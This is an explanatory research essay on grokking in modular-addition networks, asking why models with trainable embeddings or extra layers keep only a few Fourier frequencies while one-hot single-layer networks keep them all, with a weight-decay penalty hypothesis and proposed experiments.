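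The winning frequencies are sometimes easier to predict from the data than from the starting weights, as with Kunin and colleagues' unequal input waves and LeDoux's sorted training examples. In the main run with sorted examples, the spectrum of the final solution was visible by pass 30, hundreds of passes before the network generalised.

With ordinary inputs and training, even complete knowledge of the starting weights and data may not be enough to predict which frequencies survive. 575-lab had trained the p = 113 transformer once before with the same settings, seed and data split. That run ended with five frequencies (6, 21, 26, 34 and 44) instead of four. 575-lab attributes the difference to the graphics processor, which can add numbers in a different order each time. The resulting rounding errors are tiny but can grow over 40,000 steps.

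One of the two runs kept four frequencies. The other kept the same four plus frequency 6, which had grown for thousands of epochs in both runs. 575-lab is therefore strictly correct that the seed doesn't determine the number and identity of the frequencies, but the starting weights and data had decided most of the outcome. If the five frequencies had been chosen at random from the 56 possible, the chance that they would include all four from the other run would be about one in 73,000.

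## Why do many networks keep only a few frequencies?

Adding one weight matrix to a small network can reduce the frequencies it uses from all of them to a handful, and nobody has fully explained why. Lack of capacity, missing training data and weight decay on its own all fit the evidence poorly. The hypothesis that fits best, which is still untested, is that ordinary weight decay may penalize spreading the computation over many frequencies when a signal passes through three or more layers of weights.

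### One extra matrix makes the difference

McCracken and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, training five kinds of ReLU network at moduli 59 to 66. Four kinds took one-hot inputs and had one, two, three or four hidden layers. The fifth had a trainable embedding and one hidden layer. All five had the same learning rate (0.00075), weight penalty (0.00001), width and share of training pairs. Only the one-hot network with a single hidden layer learned every available frequency (29 to 33, depending on the modulus). The other four learned far fewer, and in networks with an embedding the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

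The embedding doesn't limit what the network can compute. Each token's vector has 128 numbers, more than the number of tokens here, so the embedding multiplied by the first-layer weights can equal any first-layer matrix of the one-hot network. The network can therefore still represent the full-spectrum solution, but training doesn't produce it.

McCracken and colleagues say they "don't know why" the change occurs. Their theorem shows that a few random frequencies are enough to give the right answer a good margin over the others, but this is equally true of the one-hot network, which keeps all the frequencies.

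*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It compares a one-layer transformer with a one-hot network of 128 squaring neurons, both at p = 97. For each network, it splits each weight matrix into directions ordered by strength and counts how many of the strongest must be kept for the outputs to change by at most 10%. In the transformer, this number fell from 27–53 before generalisation to 8–13 afterwards, enough for four to six circles. In the one-hot network, it stayed between 122 and 127.

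Mehendale and Chopra attribute the difference to the architecture and the one-hot targets. The one-hot network was trained to match those targets under a squared-error loss, while the transformer was trained with cross-entropy and a hundred times as much weight decay, so this comparison alone can't separate the causes.

They also trained the one-hot network with cross-entropy, and the number of first-layer directions fell to 81 or 70, depending on the learning rate. Each frequency takes up at most four directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the two tokens, so 70 directions suggest that the network uses at least 18 of the 48 frequencies. The loss seems to matter, but changing it doesn't make the one-hot network nearly as sparse as the transformer.

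### Independent neurons would cover every frequency

In a one-hot network with one hidden layer, each neuron learns a frequency almost independently of the other neurons. If M neurons each learn one of N frequencies at random, the expected number of frequencies that no neuron learns is N(1 − 1/N)ᴹ.

| Network | Neurons | Frequencies available | Expected missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
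| One-hot, p = 71 (Morwani and colleagues) | 500 | 35 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| Transformer, p = 113 (Nanda and colleagues) | 512 | 56 | 0.006 | 51 |
| Embedding, p = 59 (Ding and colleagues) | 100 per layer | 29 | 0.9 | 24 to 26 |

Independent draws fit the first network and fail completely for the other two, so something must make their neurons agree.

Dying neurons can't explain why so few frequencies remain. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, weight decay shrinks most neurons towards zero, and only a few grow. But if just 100 neurons survived at p = 113 and drew their frequencies independently, they would still cover about 47 of the 56 possible frequencies. With independent draws, the network would end with five frequencies only if about five neurons survived, but the transformer has 433 neurons that each respond mainly to one frequency.

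The starting embedding doesn't make hundreds of neurons agree on the same few frequencies by itself either. The circles' starting signals typically differ from their mean by about 9% (about 4% in radius), which is too little to have that effect, so the agreement has to develop during training.

A formula from Kunin and colleagues suggests how a trainable embedding might lead a network to keep only a few frequencies. In their network, the pull on a neuron toward frequency k is proportional to the cube of that frequency's size in the input encoding. Two of the three factors come from the two input tokens and the third from the target output. Their encoding is fixed, but in a trainable embedding, each neuron that uses a frequency contributes to the gradient on that frequency's size. The more neurons use a frequency, the more its size grows, which in turn draws in more neurons. This feedback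 could amplify small early differences until nearly all neurons use the same frequencies. Kunin and colleagues didn't study trainable encodings, so this explanation goes beyond what they derived.

### Is there too little room?

Each circle takes up two dimensions, so all 56 circles at p = 113 need 112 of the embedding's 128 dimensions. At p = 59, the 29 circles need 58.

The larger experiments of McCracken and colleagues give much stronger evidence that a lack of room is not the reason. For each transformer, they set the embedding dimension to the smallest power of two above the modulus, which left room for every circle. At modulus 4,013, the embedding had 4,096 dimensions and the 2,006 circles needed 4,012. The number of frequencies still grew only logarithmically with the modulus. The one-hot networks with two hidden layers have no embedding, and they also use only a few frequencies.

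A shortage of neurons also doesn't explain in general why networks keep only a few frequencies. Six squaring neurons can produce one frequency's cosine exactly, and the main transformer of Nanda and colleagues has nine neurons per available frequency. The five designs that McCracken and colleagues compared have at least 31 per available frequency, and in their separate width tests, wider networks tended to learn fewer frequencies. Neurons could be scarce in the networks of Ding and colleagues, which have only 100 per layer for 29 available frequencies.

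Embedding dimension does affect the count, however. When Ding and colleagues varied it from 16 to 128 at a fixed modulus, more circles survived in larger embeddings. But even the smallest embeddings weren't full. Sixteen dimensions have room for eight full circles, and only three to five survived with 128 dimensions.

Another explanation is that the circles start closer to equal in size in larger embeddings. For random Gaussian weights in d dimensions, the standard deviation of the starting signals is about 1/√d of their mean, which is 25% for d = 16 and 9% for d = 128. In a small embedding, a few circles start much larger than the rest and may dominate before the others can catch up. One could test this by rescaling the circles to equal size at the start of training for each embedding dimension. If the number of frequencies kept still rose with dimension, unequal starting sizes would not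 be the reason.

Experiments by Mehendale and Chopra suggest that networks need more independent directions during training than their final solution uses. When they limited the rank of the transformer's embedding, meaning the number of independent directions it could use, 15 of 20 runs failed to generalise. They also limited the neurons' input weights to 32, 24 or 16 directions, all more than the 13 that the final solution needs. None of these limits made the network generalise sooner on average than a control with the same extra matrix but no limit.

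### What does weight decay remove?

Without weight decay, all the circles in Ding and colleagues' networks survived and the networks failed to generalise. As the researchers increased the decay, the number of surviving circles gradually fell, with three to five left at their standard setting.

This shows that weight decay is needed to remove circles from the embedding, but it doesn't show that the network used every circle that survived without decay. A circle counts as surviving if it still has a large signal, and without decay nothing shrinks an unused circle. Ablation would show which circles the network used.

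Weight decay also can't explain the differences between architectures, since McCracken and colleagues penalised all five kinds of network equally. The one-hot ReLU network of Morwani and colleagues kept all 35 frequencies despite an ordinary L2 penalty. Decay removes whatever the loss doesn't maintain, but that doesn't explain why the loss maintains every frequency in some networks and only a few in others.

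Timing supports the same conclusion. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers all fitted their training data within 250 steps, but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The effective rank of the neurons' input weights, which measures how many directions carry substantial weight, fell fastest about 900 steps after the network generalised, however late that was. Weight decay removed 0.1% of every weight per step in these runs, so the loss must have maintained the extra directions until then, as it did in 575-lab's transformer.

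Seven transformers memorised their data but never generalised. Their effective rank fell by only 15% to 23%, compared with about 60% in those that generalised. Six of the seven also had weaker weight decay, which could explain some of the difference.

In the one-hot network with squared error, more decay led to less narrowing. The effective rank fell by about 15% late in training with no decay, but by only 0.5% with a decay of 0.1. Mehendale and Chopra explain that the strongest directions keep growing late in training and that decay restrains this growth.

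A useful next experiment would be to vary the decay in all five of McCracken and colleagues' designs and use ablation to count the frequencies each network uses. If decay alone caused the sparsity, the one-hot network with a single hidden layer would also keep only a few frequencies at some decay setting where it still generalises.

### Spreading out may cost more with more layers

The effect of weight decay may depend on how many layers of weights the signal passes through. The relevant quantity is the smallest ordinary L2 penalty for weights that produce a cosine of amplitude a in the logits.

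In a one-hot ReLU network with one hidden layer, a neuron's contribution is proportional to the size of its input weights times the size of its output weights. For a given product, the sum of squares is smallest when the two sizes are equal. Leaving out constant factors, an amplitude of a then requires a sum of squares of 2a. Two frequencies with half the amplitude each require the same total as one with the full amplitude, so the network can spread the amplitude over more frequencies without increasing the sum of squares. It can therefore use the set of frequencies that gives the widest gap, which is all of them.

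With a trainable embedding, all the neurons on a frequency share one circle. Let e be the circle's size, and let W be the sum of the neurons' input size times output size. The amplitude is a = eW and the cost is

e² + 2W = e² + 2a/e.

This total is smallest when e = a^(1/3), where it equals 3a^(2/3). Doubling the amplitude of one frequency now raises the total by only 59%, so splitting a fixed amplitude evenly between two frequencies makes the total 26% higher than keeping it on one, and splitting it over 56 makes it 3.8 times as high. The neurons are no longer independent, because they share the circle's contribution to the total.

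A second hidden layer has a similar effect, since the signal again passes through three layers of weights. With L layers of weights, the sum of squared weights is L·a^(2/L), and the advantage of concentrating on a few frequencies grows with L.

Research on other tasks supports the general idea. Mehendale and Chopra cite a 2019 result by Arora and colleagues that writing a matrix as a product of matrices strengthens gradient descent's bias towards low-rank solutions. Morwani and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Gunasekar and colleagues on two-layer linear convolutional networks. Under certain assumptions, training leads these networks to the largest margin for a fixed sum of Fourier amplitudes, which matches the cost of 2a for two layers. Neither result is about the number of frequencies in modular addition, so applying them here is a hypothesis.

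The disadvantage of using fewer frequencies is that the gap is smaller for the same total amplitude. The next table combines the two effects at p = 113. For equal plain cosines, it gives the sum of squared weights needed for the same smallest gap, relative to using all 56 frequencies.

| Frequencies | Two layers of weights | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 653 | 19.7 | 3.4 |
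| 14, 35 | 45 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.1 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| all 56 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two layers of weights, using every frequency gives the lowest penalty. With three layers, the penalty for the transformer's five key frequencies is 27% lower than for the full set, and with four it is 57% lower. A single frequency is always a bad choice. Adding a third layer is therefore enough to make the five frequencies better than the full set, though the calculation doesn't find the best possible set.

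### What the hypothesis predicts for squaring neurons

Even with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer, a squaring neuron multiplies three weights together, two input weights and one output weight. An ordinary L2 penalty therefore favours a few large neurons over many small ones, but the L2,3 norm doesn't. Morwani and colleagues remark that other norms wouldn't give them the same freedom to combine neurons.

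The hypothesis therefore predicts that one-hot squaring networks keep only a few frequencies if they train with cross-entropy and a weak ordinary L2 penalty, but keep every frequency with the L2,3 penalty. Squared error should hide this effect because its target contains every frequency equally.

| Network | Prediction | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot ReLU, one hidden layer | all frequencies | all (McCracken and colleagues; Morwani and colleagues) |
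| ReLU with embedding, one hidden layer | few | few (McCracken and colleagues) |
| One-hot ReLU, two or more hidden layers | few | few (McCracken and colleagues) |
| One-hot squaring, L2,3 penalty | all | all (Morwani and colleagues) |
| One-hot squaring, squared error | all, unless decay is strong | almost no narrowing (Mehendale and Chopra) |
| One-hot squaring, cross-entropy, ordinary decay | few | some narrowing, but probably at least 18 of 48 frequencies left (Mehendale and Chopra) |

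The last row fits the hypothesis least well. The network does use fewer frequencies as it trains, as predicted, but it still keeps far more than the handful seen in transformers. It might have dropped more if training had continued past 100,000 steps, or the hypothesis may be incomplete.

Another reason for caution is that the calculation applies directly only to plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty added to the loss. Mehendale and Chopra used AdamW, as did Ding and colleagues, and AdamW's weight decay isn't equivalent to that penalty.

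Training dynamics could also produce sparse sets of frequencies without the penalty, through the feedback between circles and neurons. Sager and colleagues made a network rely on more frequencies by equalising the learning signals, which changed how the neurons learn without changing what the network can compute. This suggests that dynamics matter at least somewhat.

One experiment could test whether networks keep only a few frequencies because of the L2 penalty or because of the training dynamics. It would train a network with an embedding and one hidden layer, applying the L2 penalty to the product of the embedding and the first-layer weights instead of to each matrix separately. The penalty would then be the same as in the one-hot network, but gradients would still pass through a shared embedding. If the network kept every frequency, the separate penalties were the cause, and if it stayed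 sparse, the training dynamics were.

### Missing data and limited time

Training on only part of the addition table is not enough to make a network sparse. Nearly all the sparse networks were trained this way, while the theorem assumes the full table. But McCracken and colleagues trained all five architectures on 90% of the pairs, and only one of the five kept every frequency. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, a one-hot network trained on half of its inputs also used all 23 frequencies.

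Some evidence also suggests that networks can be sparse even when no pairs are held out of training. McCracken and colleagues trained their transformers on every pair at moduli 7, 17 and 27, and the same logarithmic curve fits these and the larger moduli. This is a weak test, because these three moduli have only 3, 8 and 13 available frequencies, respectively. Training embedding networks on the full table at p = 113 would settle whether sparsity requires held-out pairs.

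In the published runs, one-hot networks have not become sparse and sparse networks have not recovered their missing frequencies, though either might happen with longer training. Mehendale and Chopra's one-hot network with squared error still needed 127 of its 128 directions after 100,000 steps. In the transformer that 575-lab followed, the frequencies' shares barely changed over the last 25,000 epochs.

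The formula for the weight decay penalty suggests why a missing frequency would stay missing. With three layers of weights, a new cosine of amplitude 0.001 widens the gap by a thousandth as much as one of amplitude 1, but adds a hundredth as much penalty. If a new cosine is small enough, its penalty therefore always outweighs its benefit, and weight decay removes it. With two layers, the benefit and the penalty shrink in proportion, so the benefit can outweigh the penalty even for a small cosine.

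Researchers could test why a trained network stays sparse by adding a circle for a missing frequency, along with neurons that use it, and varying the circle's starting size. If small circles shrink and large ones survive, the network stays sparse because a new circle must start above a threshold size to survive. If even small circles grow, the network was sparse only because those frequencies had disappeared earlier in training.

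### When a few frequencies are enough

Logarithmically many frequencies are enough to put the right answer's logit well above the others, which weakens the training pressure to add more. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the right answer's logit is equal in size to the total probability the network still assigns to wrong answers. In the main transformer of Nanda and colleagues, that probability falls to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the pressure to add another frequency is about four million times weaker than at the start of training.

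This helps explain why circles that fall behind don't catch up later, and why the count grows so slowly with the modulus. It doesn't explain why one-hot networks don't also stop at a few frequencies. That may be because their neurons on every frequency grow at the same time. By the time the lead is wide enough, all the frequencies are already large, and an ordinary penalty doesn't push the network to drop any of them.

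Training embedding networks with squared error would test this, because no small set of frequencies is enough under that loss. If the networks keep many more frequencies, the comfortable lead is an important part of the explanation. If they remain just as sparse, the architecture matters more. Mehendale and Chopra's one-hot results already suggest that the loss plays some role.

### Do the theorem and the observations conflict?

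The margin theorem doesn't cover the networks that keep only a few frequencies. It applies to networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer of squaring neurons, under the L2,3 norm and with the full addition table. The sparse networks of Nanda, Ding, McCracken and their colleagues all have a trainable embedding or an extra hidden layer, and none used the L2,3 norm. When the architecture is close to the theorem's, the prediction that the network uses every frequency holds even if the theorem's other conditions aren't met, as in the ReLU network of He and colleagues.

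Nobody has reported a real conflict, which would require a wide one-hot squaring network that trained to convergence with a weak L2,3 penalty and still dropped frequencies.

Sparse networks fall short of the largest margin if we compare networks with the same total amplitude in their logits, but the margin in the theorem depends on the size of the weights. By the rough calculation above for three layers of weights, the transformer's five frequencies would give a margin about 60% larger than all 56 for the same sum of squared weights. If the penalty hypothesis is right, sparse networks may be maximising their margin too, under a different measure of size. Proving that they are would require a version of the theorem for networks with a trainable embedding and an ordinary L2 penalty.
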